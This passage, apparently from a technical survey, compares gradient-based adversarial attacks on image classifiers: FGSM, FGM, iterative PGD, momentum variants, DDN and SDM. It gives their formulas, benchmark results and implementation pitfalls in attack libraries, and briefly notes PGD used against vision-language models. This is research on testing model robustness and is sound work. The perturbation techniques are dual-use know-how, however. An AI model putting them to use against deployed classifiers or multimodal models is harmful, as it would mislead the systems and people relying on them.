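FGM succeeded more often in every row, but its advantage was smallest on the network that supplied the gradient, where the linear argument applies most directly. Its advantage was largest against networks trained to resist attack. That training used one-step examples, probably mostly sign steps, so these networks may have learned to resist FGSM's pattern of changes more than adversarial perturbations in general. In that case, much of the difference between FGSM's 15.4% and FGM's 35.4% comes from the target's training examples. Ordinary networks had no such training, and FGM still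 succeeded against them more often, by 14 percentage points.

With equal l2 norms, FGM could also change individual values more than FGSM could. For a 299 by 299 photograph with a roughly Gaussian gradient, an FGM step of this length would change the most affected value by about 75 grey levels, whereas FGSM changed no value by more than 16.

*Teach Me to Trick* reports the opposite result on CIFAR-10. Its attacks had an RMSD of about 24.5 and always targeted GoogLeNet. The table gives the share of the 10,000 test images that GoogLeNet misclassified.

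| Source of the gradient | FGM success | FGSM success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet itself | 80% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 78% |
| DenseNet | 67% | 76% |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet together | 69% | 77% |
| Small network, taught by each in turn | 78% | 86% |
| Small network, taught by both at once | 73% | 83% |

FGSM did better than FGM in every row, and in every other training configuration the paper tried for the small network. The first row is the most informative because the attacker used the target's own gradient. If the loss had been linear, FGM would have raised it at least as much as FGSM did. Curvature is the more likely reason for such a consistent gap, although a rise in the loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label. The perturbations were about three times as large as an FGSM step at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. At that distance, an FGM step can overshoot along the few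 values it changes most, as in the earlier example with a curved loss.

Liu and colleagues used almost the same RMSD on ImageNet and found FGM stronger. This held even on the network that supplied the gradient, where accuracy fell to an average of 3.0% under FGM and 7.4% under FGSM. The two studies differ in image size, networks, training and number of test images, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. For now, the evidence favours FGM on large photographs and FGSM on small ones, though the evidence for small ones comes from a single study.

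### The cost in l-infinity

FGM saves l2 norm by changing some values more than others, so it usually looks worse by FGSM's own measure. At equal gain, the largest change in an FGM step divided by the largest change in an FGSM step is:

‖g‖∞ ‖g‖1 / ‖g‖2²

This ratio is never below 1. For the gradient (5, −3, 1, −1), it is 5 × 10/36 = 1.39. For a Gaussian gradient with 150,528 entries, the largest entry is typically about 4.6 times the root mean square, so the ratio is about 3.7. The FGM perturbation then has a 20% smaller l2 norm than the FGSM perturbation, but its largest change is nearly four times as large.

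FGM does better when the gradient is concentrated equally in 1% of the values. For the same gain, it changes those values by the same ε as FGSM and barely changes the other 99%. Its perturbation therefore has a 90% smaller l2 norm and the same l-infinity norm.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, regard the angle between g and sign(g) as a defect of sign-based attacks, even under an l-infinity budget. They prove that an unsigned step with the same l2 norm as a sign step has at least as large a linearised gain. But an unsigned step of that length normally exceeds the sign step's l-infinity limit. When a single step may use the whole l-infinity budget, FGSM has the largest linearised gain, whatever its angle to the gradient.

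Their argument is stronger for attacks that take many small steps, because an early unsigned step can be larger than a sign step and still keep the total perturbation within the budget. Cheng and colleagues tested this with ten-step attacks and a total l-infinity budget of 16 grey levels. They scaled each gradient to the l2 norm of the sign step it replaced and limited the total change to each value to 16. Unsigned steps raised average transfer from one Inception network to four other ordinary networks from about 22% to 33%, and both versions fooled the source network every time. When they added momentum to both versions, average transfer was nearly the same, at 49.4% for the sign steps and 49.6% for the unsigned ones.

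They also varied the scale of the unsigned step. At a very large scale, almost every value reaches the limit and the result resembles FGSM. At a very small scale, the perturbation follows the gradient closely but leaves most of the budget unused. Transfer was best at intermediate scales. Against ordinary networks, they chose a scale at which about 55% of the values moved at least as far per step as under the sign rule. Against networks with ensemble adversarial training, they chose one at which about 25% did. So partly following the gradient's direction seems to help transfer within an l-infinity budget, but following it exactly does not.

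### Smaller is not the same as harder to see

A smaller l2 norm would matter most if it made perturbations less visible. It often may, but the norm is a rough guide to visibility. Changing one pixel value by 100 grey levels gives an l2 norm of 100, and so does changing 10,000 values by one grey level each. The first change can leave a visible dot, while the second would be very hard to notice.

The l-infinity norm has the opposite weakness. Tanay and Griffin point out that it assigns the same size to a change of ε in the top left pixel and a change of ε in every pixel, although the two look different. They preferred the l2 norm for their experiments because visibility also depends on how many pixels change.

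Galloway and colleagues add that the l2 norm is not translation invariant, so a one-pixel sideways shift that a viewer would hardly notice can produce a large l2 distance. They therefore printed their altered digits alongside the distortion values. The average 3 was visible in the altered 7s, and the average 7 in the altered 3s.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the search for a norm that matches human perception as a separate research project. Until someone finds such a norm, the l2 advantage supports only a claim about Euclidean length, and people would have to look at the images to judge whether the perturbations are less visible.

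## Repeating the step: iterative versions under each budget

FGSM and FGM compute the gradient once, at the original image, and use it to take a single step that spends the whole budget. If the loss is curved, the gradient can change significantly long before the end of that step. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it relies on the linear approximation only over short distances, but it needs a backpropagation pass for every step.

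### From FGSM to projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the first iterative version of FGSM in their work on physical adversarial examples. They called it the "basic iterative method", and others call it I-FGSM. It starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the input gradient at xₜ and α is the step size. The clip function cuts each pixel back to within ε of its original value, and to the valid range.

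Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε). They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping computation manageable. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign needs ε steps to get there, so the rule allows a few extra. An ε of 8 gives 10 steps, and an ε of 16 gives 20. Above 16, ε + 4 is the smaller expression. They also ran a version that targets the least likely class.

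For an l2 budget, I-FGM replaces sign(gₜ) with gₜ/‖gₜ‖2, so each step is a small FGM step.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that I-FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation, applied to the negative of the loss. In work on adversarial examples, PGD usually means their version, which starts from a random point within the budget. Their printed formula takes the gradient at x on every step, which would mean that the direction never changes. It should take the gradient at xₜ.

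| | l-infinity budget | l2 budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single step | FGSM: x + ε sign(g) | FGM: x + ε g/‖g‖2 |
| Repeated step | xₜ + α sign(gₜ) | xₜ + α gₜ/‖gₜ‖2 |
| Name when it starts at x | I-FGSM | I-FGM |
| Random start for PGD | a point in the box around x | a point in the ball around x |
| Projection | clip each change to between −ε and ε | if ‖δ‖2 exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖2 |

Random starts also let researchers check whether the attack's result depends on where it begins. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out an isolated,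 much higher maximum that every run missed.

They also found adversarial perturbations that have a negative dot product with g, the gradient at the original image. The linearised loss predicts that these would lower the loss. FGSM and FGM can never produce them, because their steps always have a positive dot product with g.

### Staying within the budget

Projection moves a perturbation that exceeds its budget to the nearest point within the budget. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the steps so far add up to δ = (0.3, −0.4). An l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so projection clips each value, which gives (0.25, −0.25). Clipping makes the two changes equal in size, which turns the perturbation by about 8 degrees.

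Under an l2 budget, the nearest allowed point lies on the straight line back to the original image. The perturbation has length 0.5, twice the budget, so projection halves it to (0.15, −0.2) and keeps its direction. An attacker could also keep the direction under the l-infinity budget by shrinking δ to (0.1875, −0.25), but that would leave some of the first value's allowance unused.

Dong and colleagues avoid projecting onto the budget by taking T steps of size ε/T. The norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms, so T steps of norm ε/T can't add up to more than ε. This holds for both budgets if the attack starts at x. A random start may already use part of the budget.

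The perturbation usually ends up well inside the budget, though. I-FGM reaches a length of ε only if all its steps point in the same direction. I-FGSM changes a pixel by the full ε only if that pixel's gradient has the same sign at every step.

Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, measured how much of the budget I-FGSM uses. They ran ten steps of 1.6 grey levels, with ε = 16, in a targeted attack on three ImageNet networks at once. Pixels changed by only 3.2 grey levels on average, whereas a single FGSM step would change them by about 16. Random signs would have given an average of 3.9, so the gradient signs probably reversed from step to step more often than chance would predict. FGSM and I-FGSM perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in l2 norm.

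### One step against many

On the network that supplies the gradients, iterative attacks usually succeed more often. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared FGSM with PGD on a small convolutional network that classified 98.63% of clean MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy under each attack was:

| ε (0 to 1 scale) | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
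| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.3 |

The one-step and iterative attacks are almost equally strong at the smallest budgets, where the linear approximation should be most accurate. The gap between them is widest at a budget of 0.15 and closes again at 0.30, where one step already makes the model misclassify nearly every digit.

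PGD might have done better still with a larger step size. Hummel and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.2 from its random starting value. At an ε of 0.15, a pixel that started at one edge of its range could not reach the other edge, 0.3 away. The starting point mattered little, since accuracy at this ε ranged only from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random starts.

In early ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at an ε of 2. Accuracy then fell little further until ε passed 32. At 128, it was almost zero, but the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM did below an ε of 48, but stopped improving beyond that.

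Their later paper on large-scale training reports that an ordinary Inception v3 kept 25.9% accuracy at an ε of 16 under the basic iterative method, but only 0.7% under the iterative attack that targets the least likely class. Dong and colleagues ran an untargeted attack almost identical to the basic iterative method on an Inception v3 and fooled it on every image, and neither group explains the difference.

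The attack may have left some images unchanged because their gradients rounded to zero. The correct label ranked first for 25.9% of the attacked images and in the top five for 28.8%, so when the attack didn't push the correct label out of the top five, it usually left it in first place. That pattern fits the zero-gradient explanation but doesn't establish it.

Iterative attacks have a less clear record on transfer. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 images at an ε of 16, then measured transfer to Inception v4 in two ways. The transfer rate is the share of images fooling v3 that also fooled v4. The error rate is the share of all 1,000 images that v4 misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the attack.

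| Attack on Inception v3 | Error on v3 | Transfer rate to v4 | Plain error on v4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 65% | 47% | 45% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 33% | 42% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 9% | 27% |

FGSM beats the basic iterative method by 14 percentage points in transfer rate but by only 3 in plain error rate. The iterative attack fools v3 on more images, but a smaller share of those images also fools v4. The transfer rate suits an attacker who first discards every image that fails to fool the source network, while the plain error rate suits one who submits every image. FGSM's lead in plain error rate is larger if an error means that the correct label is not among the five most probable, at 22% for FGSM and 13% for the iterative method.

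Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the source network, but they did not test this. The difference in perturbation size could also contribute, because I-FGSM probably changed most pixels by much less than 16.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues also blamed overfitting. In their view, I-FGSM greedily climbs to a nearby maximum of the loss that may exist only for the source network. When they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, its transfer success gradually fell. Their remedy was momentum, a technique from network training that bases each step on a running total of past gradients:

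mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖1

MI-FGSM, the momentum version of I-FGSM, keeps a running total of gradients, mₜ, which starts at zero. Each step moves the input by α sign(mₜ₊₁), or by α mₜ₊₁/‖mₜ₊₁‖₂ in the l2 version, MI-FGM. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. Setting it to 0 removes the momentum, and setting it to 1 gives every past gradient equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the attacks transferred best to other models at around 1.

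Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its l1 norm because gradients vary widely in size between steps. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny while the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as the attack lowers that probability. With two classes, lowering the probability from 0.9999 to 0.1 makes the gradient 9,000 times larger if the score gradients stay the same. Without the division, the latest gradients would outweigh the earlier ones and the momentum would have little effect. After the division, the absolute values of each gradient's entries sum to 1. They note that another norm would also work.

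Suppose three successive gradients, after this division, are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). I-FGSM moves the second input value up, down and up again, for a net change of α. With μ = 1, the running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (1.3, 0.1) and (1.9, 0.5). Their second entry stays positive, so MI-FGSM moves the second input value up three times, for a net change of 3α.

The next table gives success rates for attacks computed on Inception v3. The l-infinity attacks used an ε of 16, the l2 attacks used the matching budget of 16√d, and the iterative attacks took ten steps.

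| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% |
| FGM | 76.2% | 41.0% |
| I-FGM | 100% | 39.9% |
| MI-FGM | 100% | 67.6% |

Momentum raised transfer sharply under both budgets without lowering success on the source network. Iteration without momentum reduced transfer to Inception v4 under both budgets, but it increased transfer from Inception v4 to Inception v3. In that direction, the success rate rose from 32.7% with FGSM to 35.8% with I-FGSM, and from 47.3% with FGM to 52.8% with I-FGM.

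Iteration improved transfer much more when the attack used several networks at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three ordinary networks, attacked the combination, and tested the resulting images on Inception v3, which they had left out of the average. FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of the images, I-FGSM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. This supports the overfitting explanation, since a perturbation that has to fool three networks can rely less on the peculiarities of any one. Averaging the scores also worked better than averaging the networks' probabilities or losses.

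For targeted attacks, the difference between one step and many is even larger. With six networks combined and an ε of 48, FGSM produced the chosen label on the attacked networks for at most 0.5% of images, while I-FGSM did so for more than 99%. FGM reached at most 0.7% under the matching l2 budget. On ordinary networks left out of the attack, I-FGSM succeeded on 3% to 9% of images and MI-FGSM on 11% to 18%. On networks with ensemble adversarial training, both stayed below 1%. The printed rule for targeted momentum accumulates the loss itself, apparently a misprint for its gradient.

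Some of the benefit of momentum may come from larger perturbations. Dong and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, because steadier steps add up to a larger l2 norm. Zhang and colleagues found that momentum raised the average pixel change from 3.2 to 9.8 grey levels at the same ε of 16. Neither group compared the methods at equal l2 norm, which would separate the effect of the steadier direction from that of the larger perturbation.

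### Dropping the sign under an l-infinity budget

Zhang and colleagues proposed another reason why momentum helps. The sign function gives a gradient entry near zero as much influence as a large one, although the sign of the small entry is less reliable. Adding up gradients over several steps averages out some of these unreliable signs. If that is the problem, an attacker could instead drop the sign function and let each pixel move in proportion to its gradient.

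Their method cuts the largest gradient entries down to a threshold, then divides by the average absolute entry. It multiplies the result by α, adds it to the perturbation, and clips each entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. With a very low threshold, this is I-FGSM. The attack generally improved as they raised the threshold, and in most cases it worked best with no threshold. Without a threshold, each step points along the gradient, as in FGM, but the total perturbation stays within an l-infinity budget.

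Cheng and colleagues scale their unsigned steps to match the l2 norm of the sign step. Zhang and colleagues match its average absolute change instead, which makes the step longer before clipping, by a factor of about 1.25 for a Gaussian gradient.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on targeted attacks, computing each on three networks and testing on a fourth. These are averages over four choices of the fourth network:

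| Attack | Success on attacked networks | Success on fourth network | Average pixel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 91.2% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 92.0% | 3.5% | 9.8 |
| Unsigned steps | 96.2% | 5.0% | 3.8 |

The unsigned steps transferred slightly better than momentum with well under half the average pixel change. Adding other techniques for improving transfer, such as randomly transforming the image before computing each gradient, raised the success rates to 15.2%, 29.2% and 35.2%. With ResNet-152 as the fourth network, however, momentum did better in four of the five set-ups.

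The average pixel change also understates the size of unsigned perturbations. Changing half the pixels by 8 gives the same average as changing all of them by 4, but the l2 norm is 41% larger. The gap between the unsigned steps and momentum might be smaller if measured by the l2 norm.

Dropping the sign helps much less when the attack already uses momentum, as expected if both changes correct the same weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' untargeted tests of transfer from Inception v3 to v4, unsigned steps with a tuned scale raised the success rate from 29.4% to 48.7% without momentum, but only from 55.1% to 59.0% with it.

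### Searching for the smallest l2 perturbation

All these attacks start from a fixed budget. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is harder, because no simple formula gives the nearest point that a network misclassifies, whereas moving a perturbation back into a ball takes one multiplication.

Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, long the standard choice, avoids this problem by using a penalty, much as the early L-BFGS search did. It minimises ‖δ‖2² + C f(x + δ), where f measures how far the image is from getting a wrong label. If C is too small, the label doesn't change, and if C is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) found that the best C for MNIST digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. The attack must therefore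 search for C separately for each image, taking up to 10,000 steps for each value it tries.

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient to choose the perturbation's direction and the predicted label to choose its length. It starts with δ = 0 and a length setting of 1 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, then repeats these steps:

1. Divide the current gradient by its l2 norm and add α times the result to δ.
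2. If the image before this step already had a wrong label, reduce the length setting by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ to exactly that length.
4. Clip the image to the valid range.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. Step 1 is a small FGM step. Unlike PGD's l2 projection, step 3 also lengthens perturbations that are too short.

For the earlier linear classifier with weights (5, −3, 1, −1), an input with a margin of 1 is 1/6, or 0.1667, from the boundary. The first perturbation has length 1.05, far more than needed, so DDN cuts the length by 5% at each step. At step 37 the length is 0.1657, just short of the boundary, and the next step raises it to 0.1740. From then on, the perturbations alternately cross the boundary and fall short of it. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations get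 slightly closer to the boundary. By step 72 the length is 0.1667.

FGM would find the right direction here in one step, but the attacker's choice of ε would still set the perturbation's length. With ε = 0.1 the attack would fail, and with ε = 1 the perturbation would be six times as long as necessary. A separate search over ε would fix the length, but on a curved loss FGM could still use only the first gradient's direction. DDN can change direction as it iterates, and it settles where the gradient at the altered image points the same way as the perturbation. Mehouachi and Jabari gave this condition for the best l2 perturbation on a curved loss.

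Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with DeepFool, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The norms are averages over successful attacks only, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Data | Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean l2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.396 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 98 | 75.4% | 1.969 |
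| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 25 | 99.7% | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.469 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 41 | 98.5% | 0.380 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 300 | 100% | 0.375 |

The CIFAR-10 perturbations are tiny, since a norm of 0.150 corresponds to an RMSD of about 0.7 grey levels. DDN took about half an hour on the ImageNet photographs, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

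DeepFool did better on ImageNet than its mean norm suggests. Its median norm, which counts failures as very large perturbations, was 0.266, compared with 0.321 for DDN. DeepFool found shorter perturbations than DDN for typical images but failed on 1.5% of all images.

### Attacks in current use

PGD has also been used against models other than ordinary image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies it to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger budgets.

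A weakness of PGD is that the experimenter has to choose the step size in advance. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth across a maximum, and if they are too small, it may run out of steps before reaching one. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size during the run. Their AutoAttack combines APGD with FAB, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, and Square, which uses random search without gradients.

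Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, argue that raising the cross-entropy loss doesn't always change the predicted label, and that adjusting the step size doesn't fix this. In one of their examples, an altered image has a loss of 1.196, but the attack fails because the network gives the correct class a probability of 30% and no other class more than 20%. A second version of the same image has a lower loss, 1.057, because the correct class gets 35%. This attack succeeds, though, because one wrong class gets 57%.

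Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) takes projected gradient steps but changes its loss function as it runs. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages widen the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one, while lowering the probabilities of the next most probable wrong classes.

They tested SDM on networks trained to resist PGD. The table shows success rates against a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with 500 steps in total for each attack.

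| Attack | l-infinity budget of 8/255 | l2 budget of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 56.55% | 71.12% |
| APGD | 57.28% | 71.95% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 72.64% |

The differences are small on this network but larger with some other training methods. On a ResNet-34 trained with the MART defence, SDM succeeded on 54.43% of images under the l-infinity budget and APGD on 49.37%. Averaged over four defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM came within 0.25 percentage points of the full AutoAttack with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average by 0.41 points.

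In Liu, Hu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, APGD did slightly better than SDM at l-infinity budgets of 16/255 and above and at l2 budgets of 1.5 and above. At 16/255, for example, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. They nevertheless write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried.

Their l2 results are uncertain for another reason. The printed update divides the gradient by its l2 norm and then takes its sign, so the division has no effect. With their step size of 0.2, a sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of about 11, eleven times the budget. Projection would shrink the step to fit the budget, leaving a perturbation close to the FGSM direction. If the code follows this formula, the l2 column for SDM reports results for a repeated sign step inside an l2 ball instead of a repeated FGM step.

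## Pixel ranges, zero gradients and software implementations

Both rules take only a few lines of code. For one input x with correct label y and pixels between 0 and 1:

```
g = gradient of J(x, y) with respect to x

FGSM:   step = ε * sign(g)
FGM:    step = ε * g / l2_norm(g)

x_adv = clip(x + step, 0, 1)
```

The derivation of the two rules ignored the last line, assumed that g is not zero, and dealt with one input at a time. A working program has to handle that line, zero gradients and multiple inputs, and how it does so can change an attack's success rate by a lot.

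### Clipping to the valid range

Suppose the image is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.2) and the gradient is again g = (5, −3, 1, −1). Both rules add to the first value, but it is already at its maximum of 1 (white), so clipping cancels that change.

| Attack | Perturbation after clipping | l2 norm | Linearised gain | Gain without clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
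| FGM, ε = 0.2 | (0, −0.1, 0.033, −0.033) | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| FGM, ε = 0.2, rescaled | (0, −0.181, 0.060, −0.060) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.20 |

Clipping halves FGSM's gain, and the other three values can't make up the loss because they have already moved by the full 0.1. The clipped step is still the best available under the linear approximation, since the l-infinity budget and the pixel range both limit each value separately.

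FGM loses more from clipping because most of its budget went into the first value. The clipped step has an l2 norm of only 0.11, out of a budget of 0.2. An l2 budget lets the attacker use the remainder on other values. Multiplying the step by 1.81 before clipping raises the final l2 norm to 0.2 and the gain to 0.66.

Finding this multiplier is awkward because increasing it can push more values to their limits. Programs used to find it by binary search. In *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, Rauber and Bethge (2020) showed how to compute it exactly. Each pixel's squared change grows in proportion to the squared multiplier until the pixel reaches its limit, then stays constant. The squared norm of the whole perturbation is therefore piecewise linear in the squared multiplier. The algorithm sorts the points at which pixels reach their limits, finds the linear segment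 on which the squared norm reaches ε², and solves one linear equation.

With an l2 budget of 0.6 in the example, the second value falls by 0.5 and the fourth by 0.2, which takes both to zero. The third value rises by 0.265, which uses up the rest of the budget. Above a budget of about 1.14, every value is at its limit and no multiplier is large enough to use the whole budget. The short NumPy program in the paper then stops with an error.

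The method works for every p-norm with finite p. Rauber and Bethge present it for perturbations in general, including random noise, but it suits FGM especially well. Every perturbation entry that has not reached its limit stays proportional to its gradient entry, so the rescaled step has the largest linearised gain possible within both the l2 budget and the pixel range.

Clipping also distorts comparisons between the two attacks. The usual conversion gives FGM an l2 budget of ε√d, which assumes that FGSM changes every value by ε. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and half of those have a negative gradient. Clipping then cancels 40% of FGSM's changes and reduces the l2 norm of its perturbation to 77% of ε√d. A fair comparison requires measuring both perturbations after clipping.

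Saving the altered image as an 8-bit file can remove even more of the perturbation. An l2 budget of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph gives a root-mean-square change of 0.33 grey levels. If the gradient is roughly Gaussian, about 87% of FGM's changes are smaller than half a grey level, so they round to zero.

### Zero and very small gradients

If the whole gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image because sign(0) is 0, but FGM divides zero by zero. This gives NaN ("not a number"), and later calculations that use it usually give NaN too.

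Libraries guard against zero norms and invalid gradients in different ways. The attack library CleverHans sets a lower limit of 10⁻¹² on the norm when it shrinks a perturbation to fit its budget, according to a copy of its code published by IRT SystemX. A TensorFlow function for computing these steps has a similar limit called "epsilon", a name that is easy to confuse with the budget. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox replaces NaNs in the gradient with zeros and logs a warning, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. The function scio's *fgm_direction* returns zeros for a zero gradient and raises an error if any entry is infinite or NaN.

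The effect of the small constant depends on where the programmer applies it. A lower limit of 10⁻¹² on the gradient's norm rarely has any effect, but the same limit on the sum of squares, before taking the root, is equivalent to a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the norm. The shortest gradient in AI Village's sample of CIFAR-10 images had a norm of 2 × 10⁻⁶, only twice that limit. On a slightly more confident model, some gradients would fall below the limit, and their FGM steps would be shorter than ε without any warning.

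FGM can also fail on gradients that FGSM handles correctly. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. If every gradient entry is around 10⁻²⁵, the signs are intact and FGSM works. But the squares are around 10⁻⁵⁰, so the computed l2 norm is zero. Dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry before computing the norm avoids the problem. With 16-bit numbers, which many programs use to save time and memory, the squares of entries below about 0.0002 round to zero.

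Both attacks can fail on a very confident model even if it isn't robust. In the earlier example with two inputs, the scores at (0.5, 0.5) are 1 and 0. Multiplying both by 20 gives the wrong class a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Because the other score is constant, only the correct class's score contributes to the gradient. Its contribution contains the factor p_y − 1, which is now zero, so the computed gradient is zero.

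FGSM and FGM then return the original image at every ε, so the model appears perfectly robust, even though moving both values by slightly more than 0.25 in the right directions still changes the label, as before. Dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax, as Croce and Hein did, restores the gradient. Using the gap between the two scores as the loss also works, because it skips the softmax. Rounding is only one cause of useless gradients, since training can also produce a network whose gradients mislead a one-step attack.

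### One norm for each example

Programs usually attack many images at once and store all their gradients in one array. FGM must divide each image's gradient by that image's own norm. Dividing the whole array by a single norm makes the images share one budget. With 100 gradients of equal length, each image would move by ε/10. With unequal gradients, most of the budget would go to the images that the model classifies least confidently. If a batch included the images with the longest and shortest gradients in AI Village's sample, the image with the shortest gradient would move by less than a thousandth of ε. FGSM avoids this problem because it takes the sign of each value separately.

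AI Village's code flattens each image's gradient into one row, normalises the rows, and restores the original shape. Flattening is necessary because PyTorch's normalising function works along the second axis by default, which usually holds the three colour channels in colour images. Without flattening, each pixel's colour change would have length ε, and the change to a 32 by 32 image would have an l2 norm of 32ε instead of ε.

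Normalising the gradient correctly should cancel the effect of averaging the loss over a batch, but Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that larger batches still made attacks weaker. They tested one-step and 32-step attacks under both norms on four ImageNet classifiers, using batches of 1 to 128 images. The success rate fell most for the 32-step l2 attack on Inception v3, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128.

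Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect. Using 16-bit numbers weakened the attacks at every batch size, but at large batch sizes, 16-bit attacks with a summed loss were often stronger than 32-bit attacks with an averaged loss.

Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, and the 16-bit results fit that explanation. But vanishing gradients don't fully explain why the drop was larger for l2 attacks than for l-infinity attacks. Squares that round to zero, or a fixed lower limit on the norm, would affect only the l2 attacks, but Redgrave and Crum didn't test either. A single norm for the whole batch can't be the cause, because switching from an average to a sum would then have made no difference.

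They also warn that using a summed loss in adversarial training could require new learning rates and other settings. A program that calculates the attack and the weight update separately can avoid this by summing the loss for the attack and averaging it for the update.

### Three attack libraries

The three best-known libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and CleverHans, organise these attacks differently. The table summarises their one-step attacks, using the documentation for ART and Foolbox and IRT SystemX's copy of the PyTorch function for CleverHans.

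| | ART | CleverHans | Foolbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | FastGradientMethod | fast_gradient_method | LinfFastGradientAttack (FGSM), L2FastGradientAttack (FGM) |
| Norms | l-infinity, l1, l2 | l-infinity, l1, l2 | l-infinity, l2 |
| Default norm | l-infinity | none | depends on the attack chosen |
| Default ε | 0.3 | none | none |
| Random start | optional, off by default | not offered | optional, off by default |
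| Search for the smallest ε | optional, off by default | not offered | not offered |

ART and the older CleverHans documentation use the name "Fast Gradient Method" for every norm. ART's default norm is l-infinity, so "FGM" with its default settings is FGSM. MindSpore's security library has a class with the same name as ART's, but it defaults to the l2 norm with an ε of 0.07 times the data range. For an image of a handwritten digit on a 0 to 1 scale, ART's default step has an l2 norm of up to 8.4, about 120 times that of MindSpore's.

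ART's default ε also stays at 0.3 when the user changes the norm. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows a visible change to every pixel of a digit, but the matching l2 budget is 8.4, which is 28 times larger. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, 0.3 is less than one grey level under either norm.

If the user supplies no labels, ART uses the model's predictions as labels. When the model misclassifies an image, the attack therefore raises the loss on the wrong label and may push the model towards the right one.

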